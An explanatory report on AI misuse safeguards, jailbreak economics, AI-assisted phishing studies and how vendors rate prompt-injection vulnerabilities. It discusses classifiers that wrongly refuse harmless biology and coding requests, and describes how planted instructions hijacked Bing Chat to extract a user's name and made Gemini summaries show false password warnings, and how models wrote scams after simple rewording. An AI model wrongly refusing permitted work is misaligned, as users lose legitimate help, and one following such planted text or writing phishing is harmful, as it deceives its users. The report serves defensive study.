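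Added harm has weaknesses as a standard, though. If companies measure their models against one another, each can excuse a lapse by pointing to a rival with poorer safeguards, and every weakly protected release raises the baseline for judging the next. Each lapse can then seem to make little difference even as the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous. Public information can also be scattered, contradictory or hard to follow, so a model that selects the correct parts and adapts them to an attacker's situation adds something even if every fact was already online. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by lowering the score when an attacker needs expertise to sort good outputs from bad ones.

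The customer's door lock is an easier case. If videos of the technique are readily available online, the assistant broke its provider's policy but told the customer almost nothing new. The same would be true of a phishing email that any other chatbot could write, although the email might still embarrass the company whose name appears on the assistant.

#### One input for many questions

A universal jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. Davies contrasts it with a single toxic output. Serious projects such as developing a weapon take many exchanges with a model, and an attacker needs reliable help at each stage.

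A simple calculation shows why reliability matters. If a project needs $n$ forbidden answers and an attacker has probability $p$ of getting each one, the chance of getting them all on the first try is

$$P = p^{n}$$

assuming that the attempts are independent. With 20 answers and $p = 0.5$, this is about one in a million. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, it is 36%. Real attackers can retry, which helps them a great deal, but every blocked attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the account.

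Breadth also matters because criminals can share a universal jailbreak and apply it to targets its discoverer never considered, whereas a narrow one that works on one vulnerability is useless for the next target.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding universal jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, and reports that it varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because $14,000 is only the cost below which FAR.AI's own attacks failed. Other attackers may have better ideas or more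 money, and $14,000 is a small sum for a well-funded criminal group.

### Classifiers for misuse

Since learned refusals can fail, some providers add classifiers built to detect dangerous use. Anthropic had long used them to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and expanded them considerably for Fable 5. The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

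When a classifier flags a request, the software sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This applies the added-harm argument, since a biology student still gets an answer and an attacker gets no more than a model already on the market would provide. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse a dangerous question.

Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. The wording of a request may not show whether it comes from a tester hired by a bank or from someone trying to rob it. Anthropic divides cybersecurity uses into four groups. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing known bugs. The other two groups are high-risk activities, such as developing exploits, and lower-risk ones, such as scanning public systems. For now, Fable 5's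 classifiers are meant to block the high-risk group for everyone. Approved security organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

#### Measured gains

In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody tried to evade them, so the result shows only that they recognise open misuse. Tests with determined attackers are more informative. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests, with and without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. However, developers are most likely to have prepared for public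 techniques, and a real attacker is unlikely to stop after one message.

After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known attack, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extremely strong.

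#### Wrongful refusals and other costs

The gains depend on deliberately blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic sets the classifiers to intervene unless a request looks clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests they catch a "safety margin". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes a company representative as saying the launch settings were "deliberately more conservative" than they might later be.

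The margin makes jailbreaks harder to score. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique gave access to routine defensive work inside the margin, which the classifiers block only as a precaution. A wider margin means more bypasses that release nothing dangerous. A cautious provider could therefore report more successful jailbreaks than a careless one whose filter never blocked those harmless requests.

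At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes real attempts at misuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower, but most of the interventions were probably mistakes. For example, if the classifiers intervened in 40,000 of a million sessions and 1,000 of those involved real attackers, 97.5% of the interventions would have affected legitimate users. The effect was also uneven across users. Anthropic initially sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have encountered the classifiers far more often than a novelist.

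Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change benefited people asking about lab results or symptoms, among others. The size of the reduction suggests that the original filter was broad, but a separate test with attackers is needed to show whether the narrower filter catches dangerous requests equally well. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the classifier that stopped Amazon's technique flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than its predecessor.

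Hidden safeguards can also mislead users, who may mistake a restricted answer for the best the model can do and base their own work on it. One of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted work on developing advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made it visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

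Classifiers also require people and data. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks spread across many requests. The company acknowledged that this policy harmed its relations with customers. It now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne, although some companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes.

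#### The pause of November 2026

By November, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them.

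The pause on releases is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in Johnson's headline. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. It was meant mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

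Classifiers have to miss fewer dangerous requests as models become more capable, because each miss does more damage. The harm depends on how far the model's answer exceeds what an attacker could get elsewhere. Routing flagged requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of flagging legitimate requests by mistake, but it doesn't stop the dangerous requests that the classifier misses.

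## Social engineering through and with AI systems

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access. For example, a phishing email that a chatbot should have refused to write does no harm until somebody believes it. Palo Alto Networks also uses the term for persuading a model, which deceives no person. The difference matters to the travel company because it can stop its assistant from making refund decisions, but it can't control what its customers decide.

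An attacker can use an AI system to deceive people in three ways: hijack an assistant so that it misleads its user, have a model write deceptive messages, or use leaked names, rules and procedures to make a false story convincing. Researchers have sent model-written phishing messages to thousands of people. The evidence on hijacked assistants comes mostly from demonstrations and laboratory studies, and the evidence on leaked details is indirect.

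### Assistants that deceive their own users

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues planted instructions that told a search assistant to find out its user's real name. They tested this on their own mock-up and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In one session, the researchers played the user and asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about their plans and their work. When they claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" and an access code supposedly generated from that name.

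The hidden instructions told the model to get the user's name without raising suspicion, but they suggested no topics or techniques. The model could then pass the name to the attacker in a search query or a web address. Greshake and colleagues suggest that a government could identify journalists or whistle-blowers this way by planting text on pages they are likely to visit. In another test, the instructions told Bing Chat to convince the user that she had won a gift card, and it added, without being told to, that the offer would soon expire. Because the researchers knew about the attack, the sessions show how a hijacked model behaves but not how many people would give it their names.

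A more practical version appeared in July 2025. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw that an anonymous researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The attacker sends an email containing text that the recipient can't see, such as white text on a white background. If she asks Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarise the email, the summary ends with a false warning that someone has stolen her password and a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect.

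The sender of an ordinary scam email has to persuade the recipient that he works for Google, but this warning appears in Google's own product when she asks for a summary. Figueroa still rated the social impact as only moderate, because the recipient has to request the summary and then act on it. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of real attacks. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and had blocked phishing links. Google had also published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024, but the technique still worked a year later.

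Users are slow to notice when an assistant is not usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. A model then argued for one answer in conversations about five of the questions. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%, and the researchers regard the two as equally persuasive.

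The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the model's argument. Someone who receives a false password warning is in much the same position, and may learn that it was false only after losing money.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, went beyond quiz answers by observing what people did. Fifteen participants set up a Windows computer with help from a security chatbot, which gave good advice on three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. It might recommend a password of three or four characters and say that modern practice no longer required long ones. Eight participants followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. However, they had been told to act on the chatbot's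 advice and had no internet access to check it, so some may have been following the experiment's instructions more than trusting the chatbot, as the quotation in the title suggests.

### Models that write the messages

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email with a link, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. A criminal who wants a model to write such a message may have to get around its safety policy, but this is often easy. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that most models refused explicit requests for phishing but complied after simple rewording. A good phishing email can differ from an honest one only in the sender's intention, so a model that refused everything suspicious would also refuse much ordinary office email.

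In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six leading models of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four categories tested. In a separate example, Meta's assistant wrote a scam email for a user who had stated that the aim was to take people's money.

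The researchers then sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, a rate of about 4.5% per email. Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", which is too strong because a click alone may not give an attacker a password or money. The experiment shows that model-written scams can work on older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that they work better than scams written by people.

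#### Success per message

Earlier experiments compared phishing emails written by AI with emails written by humans. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 participants clicked on GPT-4's emails more often than on ordinary phishing, but much less often than on emails that humans wrote using a psychological method. A year later, Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. For one group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a tailored email without human help. These emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as those by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

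The tie with the experts is limited evidence that the model is equally skilled. The experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research for everyone in their group, whereas the model tailored each of its messages. Each group also had about 25 people, so three more clicks would have changed its result by 12 percentage points. The participants had signed up for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more likely to click than an employee with a full inbox. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) gives the same figures because it is a later version of the same study, not a replication.

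Microsoft's summary of its 2025 threat report gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) seems to restate this as "a 450% increase", but going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%. The matching figures suggest that Microsoft's numbers come from the 2024 experiment. If so, a claim about "every organization" is based on two groups totalling about 50 people.

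*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence. The experiment took place during phishing training at a German university with 7,741 staff. For each person with a public profile, software searched for their email address, and small open models summarised the results, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. Other staff received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password request written by a human. A security researcher also wrote tailored emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each.

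| Study | People | Clicks on AI-written emails | Clicks on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023 | 112 | 30% to 44% | Ordinary phishing 19% to 28%; human method 69% to 79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | Tailored 54%; tailored with human edits 56% | Ordinary phishing 12%; human experts 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | 11% of people | No comparison |
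| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | Generic 3.7%; tailored 10.4% | Generic 4.1%; tailored 24.2% |

The 10.4% click rate is 330 clicks on 3,177 delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% because, for this group alone, they divided by the number of emails sent. They conclude that tailoring by a model almost triples the click rate, but most of the people who got generic emails had no public profile, so the comparison is between different kinds of people. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public profiles. Averaged over those groups, the recipients clicked on roughly 7% of the model's generic emails and 5% of the human-written ones. By that fairer comparison, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2. The topics of the emails also differed, and a conference invitation may appeal to academics more than a password request does.

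The human researcher did far better than the models. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so their true click rate could plausibly be between 17% and 34%, but even the low end is well above the models' 10.4%. Stronger models might have narrowed the gap, because the ones tested ran on a single graphics card and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial. The university had also told its staff to expect phishing, which probably reduced clicks on both human-written and model-written emails.

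Phishing with AI is more reliable than generic spam, but these experiments do not show that it is more reliable than phishing by a skilled person who has spent a few minutes learning about the victim.

#### Cost and volume

What the skilled person can't do is write to thousands of people. The number of clicks an attacker can expect depends on the budget $B$, the cost of each email $c$ and the click rate $p$:

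$$\text{clicks} = \frac{B}{c} \times p$$

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 tailored emails, or 3 cents each. At that price, $100 buys about 3,300 emails, which would bring in nearly 350 clicks at a click rate of 10.4%. If a skilled writer costs $50 an hour, the same $100 buys two hours of work, which would produce 17 emails and about four clicks. The writer gets more than twice as many clicks per email, but far fewer for the same money.

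This calculation is somewhat too favorable to the attacker. It leaves out the cost of building the system, registering web addresses and profiting from each click, and it assumes there are 3,300 suitable people to email. Heiding and colleagues similarly put their cost at about 4 cents an email, compared with 34 minutes of manual work, and estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That estimate depends on how much money an attacker makes from each victim, which a click experiment can't measure.

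Generic phishing was already nearly free. Microsoft describes Tycoon2FA, a criminal subscription service, as having generated tens of millions of phishing emails. The saving matters for tailored messages, which criminals used to reserve for targets who justified the effort. A tailored message to a night receptionist at a small hotel was probably not worth 34 minutes of work, but it may well be worth spending 4 cents on.

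### Leaked details that make a story convincing

An attacker needs to know something about the victim to tailor an attack, and an AI system can leak that information. Someone who had extracted the travel company's system prompt could phone a new employee, quote the $150 refund limit correctly and claim to be calling for the duty manager, who can approve exceptions. A leaked booking would be worse, because the attacker could send the customer a message that names her, her Lisbon hotel and her Friday arrival, and asks her to confirm her card. It would look like something only the company could have sent.

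No published experiment seems to follow a leak from an AI system all the way to a deceived person. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested one step, the use of details about a target's job in phishing emails. They asked 180 US workers for facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o turned these into simulated phishing emails, usually eight per person. Participants knew the emails were simulated and said what they would do with each one.

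| Facts available to the model | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last group of emails clearly did better than the first. Among people who would not have clicked, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more detailed, while more people would just delete it. This drop matters because a report lets a security team warn everyone else.

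Wrong details made some participants suspicious. One distrusted an email about lesson plans because the job involved none, and another pointed out that the company had no events coordination team. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used public social media posts, also found that among its 35 model-written emails, the more personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious. Both results are about impressions, which may not match behaviour. A person who says in a survey that she would open a link may not do so at work, or may do so more readily when she is busy and nobody has mentioned phishing.

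More information did not always help the attacker in the German experiment. Staff with short or medium-length profiles clicked on over 12% of the tailored emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%, hardly more than they did on generic ones. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific facts. People with long profiles may also be warier, though their response to generic emails gives only weak support for that. Even a small leak can be useful to an attacker, and a name, a hotel and a date are probably enough.

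### What protects the person

The false warning in Gemini's summary was convincing because the attacker's words looked like Google's. Figueroa recommends that providers remove invisible text before the model receives it and visually separate the model's words from material taken from an email. If the booking assistant displayed anything from a hotel's page in a box labelled with the hotel's name, a request for card details would at least appear to come from the hotel. The surrounding software has to add the label, since a hijacked model could leave it out. Summaries are harder to label because they blend the source's content into new sentences.

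A provider can also keep suspicious material away from the user. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may display a security warning, leave the suspicious content out of its answer or decline to answer. The last two options do not require the user to judge the content, but if Gemini mistakenly treats harmless content as suspicious, the user would lose a summary she wanted.

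Restricting links removes one easy way for a deceived user to act on a false message. The travel company could let its assistant show only links to the company's own site and use ordinary software to enforce the restriction. That would block the fake card page but not the phone number in Figueroa's example, so he also suggests scanning answers for phone numbers and urgent security language. A hotel assistant has to give out phone numbers, however, so the company could take them from its own records and block any that appear only in text from outside.

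#### Whether warnings help

A disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes does very little to help people notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents they had compromised. Some participants saw a disclaimer at the start, some saw a small reminder beside every answer, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious and required a response. Afterwards, 8.6% of the disclaimer group, 20.0% of the reminder group and 25.0% of the alert group said that they had noticed something odd, or might have. Only 2.7% of the disclaimer group correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% of the alert group.

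Interruptions worked best where checking was easy. In a web search task, about 10% of participants noticed a problem when shown the disclaimer, and half did when shown the alert. In a travel task, where the agent had inflated one company's price, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Customers may dismiss the alert if checking would mean comparing fares on several sites.

The experiment probably overstates how useful alerts would be in a product. Every task contained an attack, so the researchers could not measure how often an alert would make people distrust a sound answer. The alerts also depended on software recognising suspicious output, and if software can do this reliably, it might be better to block the output. There was no group without a warning, and the exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. Some participants who missed the attack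 trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after their safety.

Better-targeted warnings can change behaviour. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a three-month field test from 2021 with 1,218 employees. The test used predictions of how susceptible people were to phishing websites to guide the warnings. Employees who received these warnings made between three and six times fewer risky transactions than the comparison groups. This is stronger evidence than survey answers, but the warnings concerned websites, and it is unclear whether they would work as well against a trusted assistant.

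A model can also warn users about messages that look suspicious. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are far too few to establish that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. The detection rate still compares well with that of the German university's commercial filter, which flagged one of 3,949 emails in the phishing experiment.

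#### Confirming through another channel

Unlike screening and warnings, confirming a claim through a separate channel doesn't rely on someone or something noticing the lie. If an assistant tells the customer that her card has failed, she can open her bank's app or call the number printed on the card and learn that the claim is false, however convincing it was. Calling a number that the assistant supplied is not a safe check, because in Figueroa's example the attacker answers. The same rule would protect the travel company's new employee, who could hang up and call the duty manager on the number in the staff directory.

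There is little direct evidence for this advice. The closest comes from a survey by Francia and colleagues, in which participants explained what had made emails convincing or suspicious. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 gave it as a reason for suspicion. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link, and another would have expected a phone call. People evidently notice when a request comes through an unusual channel, but the survey did not test whether a rule to confirm requests would reduce losses.

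The second channel must also be outside the attacker's control. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports growing threats through Teams, so a reassuring message there may come from the same criminal who sent the email. Calling a number already on file is a safer way to confirm a payment or a change of bank details.

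## How severity is rated and which failures count as vulnerabilities

Suppose a stranger tells the travel company that text on a hotel's page can make the company's booking assistant give false answers. The company must decide whether to treat this as a security vulnerability or a quality complaint. Security engineers usually handle a vulnerability, and the stranger may earn a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report flaws. A quality complaint may end up in a feedback form.

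Companies mostly count a failure as a vulnerability if it has security impact, meaning that it harms someone's data, account or systems rather than only producing objectionable content. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept reports of prompt injections that steal a user's data. Their rules are less consistent on leaked system prompts and false recommendations, and Microsoft and Google have both changed theirs.

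### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a table that its security staff use as a guideline when they sort reports about AI systems. The ratings below come from the version in use in November 2024.

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the user | Critical |
| Do the same with one or more clicks from the user | Important |
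| Influence or manipulate the output | Content-related issue |
| Extract another user's input to the model | Important if the input is confidential, otherwise low |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI, so a false answer gets no security rating, not even the lowest. Staff also consider how easy an attack is to carry out, but the severity table has no column for the number of victims or the size of the loss.

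Microsoft's original 2023 rules were broader. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a manipulated response that only the attacker could see was out of scope, but one shown to other users received a higher severity. The severity of prompt extraction depended on how confidential the prompt was. By November 2024, Microsoft treated manipulated output as a content issue regardless of who saw it, and prompt extraction was out of scope even for confidential prompts.

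In the later table, Microsoft classifies false content by how the attacker produced it. If an attacker tampers with a model's training data and the model then shows false content to other users, Microsoft rates the flaw critical. If the attacker plants the same falsehood on a web page that the model reads, Microsoft considers it a content issue, which gets no severity rating. Poisoned training data can affect every user of a model for months, which justifies a higher rating, but hardly a jump from no rating to critical. Instructions planted in an assistant's memory fall between the two because they persist but affect one user at a time. Microsoft's security researchers described an assistant with such instructions in its memory as "compromised", although it only recommended a supplier.

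Whether a vulnerability is rated critical or important depends on what counts as user interaction. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the attacker sends an email, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot for something, it retrieves the email and leaks private data through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. The attacks are called "zero-click" even though no data leaks until the victim uses Copilot.

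The term therefore refers only to the steps an attack requires beyond ordinary use. This is reasonable, since an employee can learn not to click strange links but can hardly avoid the assistant her employer gave her. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) nonetheless refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

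### Google's and OpenAI's bounties

Google published its first reward criteria for AI products in October 2023. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied until October 2025, a prompt injection qualified for a reward if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. It also qualified if it affected a tool whose response was used to make decisions directly affecting victims. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. The rules excluded jailbreaks and false answers in the attacker's own session, and anything harmful that people could already do with other tools.

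Google based the payment on an attack's impact and probability. An attack that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one that scored low on both earned only a mention in the hall of fame. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Unlike Microsoft's table, these rules explicitly let staff treat a $10 loss differently from a $10,000 one.

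In October 2025 Google moved AI vulnerability reports to a new programme that pays according to what the attack does and which product it affects. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the main amounts. An attack that modifies a victim's account or data, which Google calls a rogue action, earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. Phishing enablement and model theft earn up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. With bonuses, a single report can earn up to $30,000.

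In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google write that the programme covers data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both report that prompt injections are out of scope, which is misleading because the exclusion is for what Google calls content-related issues. A report of hidden text that makes Gemini email out a user's files therefore qualifies for a reward, but a report that a user talked Gemini into writing something rude does not.

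OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March for harms that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The hijacking must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI will not reward reports of, for example, rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

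#### The 50% threshold

A threshold makes reports easier to check, but 50% is a poor measure of danger. If text on a hotel's page hijacked the booking assistant only 10% of the time, it would fail OpenAI's test and still affect about 100 of every 1,000 customers whose assistants opened the page. An attacker who can make $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, succeeds at least once with probability

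$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

At $p = 0.1$, 20 attempts give the attacker an 88% chance.

Rare failures are hard for a company to verify, however. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google staff cannot reproduce a report, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries. In that last case, a tester who tried 100 times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing it. A company could instead ask for a log of, say, 200 attempts and judge the observed rate together with the harm. A failure that leaks a mailbox 5% of the time is surely worth fixing, but one that produces a silly answer 60% of the time may not be.

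### Other companies' policies

Many AI companies have no public rules of this kind. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI issues. The table shows how many policies included or excluded some common types of failure.

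| Type of failure | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept failures described by their security impact, such as access to someone else's data. They are less consistent about failures described by technique or output quality. The numbers are small, but this pattern resembles the rules of the three large developers.

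The most common reasons for exclusion were that a report showed too little impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that staff could not reproduce the failure consistently. "Expected behaviour" is the weakest of these reasons. A company may well expect its model to follow planted instructions some of the time, but that does not reduce the harm to a customer whose bookings leak as a result.

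Exclusion does not seem to reflect a general reluctance to pay for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for them as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### CVE, CVSS and AIVSS

A flaw that a company accepts as a vulnerability may receive a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number lets organisations refer to the same flaw, but it does not measure severity. Large software companies usually assign CVE numbers for their own products, so their policies influence what enters the catalogue. CSO Online (2026) reported on prompt injection flaws in two products for building business agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both flaws could allow data to be sent to an attacker.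 One received a CVE number with a high severity rating, while the other, described as critical, reportedly received none.

Severity scores often come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 appeared in 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, whose arithmetic is easier to follow. If an attack causes some loss and the damage stays within the vulnerable system, the base score is

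$$6.42\,\big[1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)\big] + 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U$$

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which can be 0, 0.22 (low) or 0.56 (high). The other four terms depend on how the attacker reaches the system ($V$), how complex the attack is ($K$), what privileges it needs ($P$) and whether a user must do something ($U$). For a simple attack over the internet that needs no account, the first three are 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85. $U$ is 0.85 if the user need not do anything and 0.62 otherwise. Such an attack scores 7.5 if it causes a high loss of confidentiality without a click, and 6.5 with one.

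CVSS was designed for software that behaves the same way each time, so it is poorly suited to prompt attacks that work only some of the time. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, CVSS can reflect that only in the complexity term, which has two values. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to address such gaps by adding factors specific to agents, including their autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to AIVSS and eight other frameworks. Somebody still has to decide whether a false hotel recommendation is a vulnerability before either system can be used to score it.

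Words such as "critical" are also ambiguous unless the writer names the scale. The French article *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw that let attackers steal emails, files and login codes after a single click. The headline uses the word "critical", but Microsoft's table would rate the flaw "important" because it requires a click. Neither label is necessarily wrong, since the table is only a guideline and other scales use different thresholds.

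### One planted sentence, four outcomes

A hotel owner hides one sentence on his page in text that only software will read. A customer asks the booking assistant about parking, and it opens the page. What happens next depends on what the sentence asks for:

- The assistant praises the hotel as the quietest in Lisbon, although it stands under a flight path.
- It adds the travel company's house rules to its answer, including the $150 refund limit.
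- It shows the customer a link to "parking details". The link's address contains her bookings, and when she clicks it, the owner's server receives them.
- It refunds her $150 without asking her. The owner has promised his guests a discount and wants the travel company to pay for it.

The table shows how Microsoft, Google and OpenAI might each rate the outcomes if they had built the assistant. The ratings are interpretations, because none of the companies has ruled on this case. The payments listed for Google are its current amounts for a flagship product.

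| Outcome | Microsoft | Google until October 2025 | Google since October 2025 | OpenAI | CVSS 3.1, if scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | Content-related issue | Unclear | Out of scope as content | Probably out of scope | 5.3 |
| Leaked house rules | Not in scope | In scope only if the rules are sensitive | Probably out of scope | Possibly in scope as proprietary information | 5.3 |
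| Bookings sent out after a click | Important | In scope, perhaps $1,337 to $5,000 | Data theft, up to $15,000 | In scope if it works at least half the time | 4.3 or 6.5 |
| Refund without a click | Critical | In scope, perhaps $1,337 to $5,000 | Rogue action, up to $20,000 | In scope if harmful and it works at least half the time | 5.3 |

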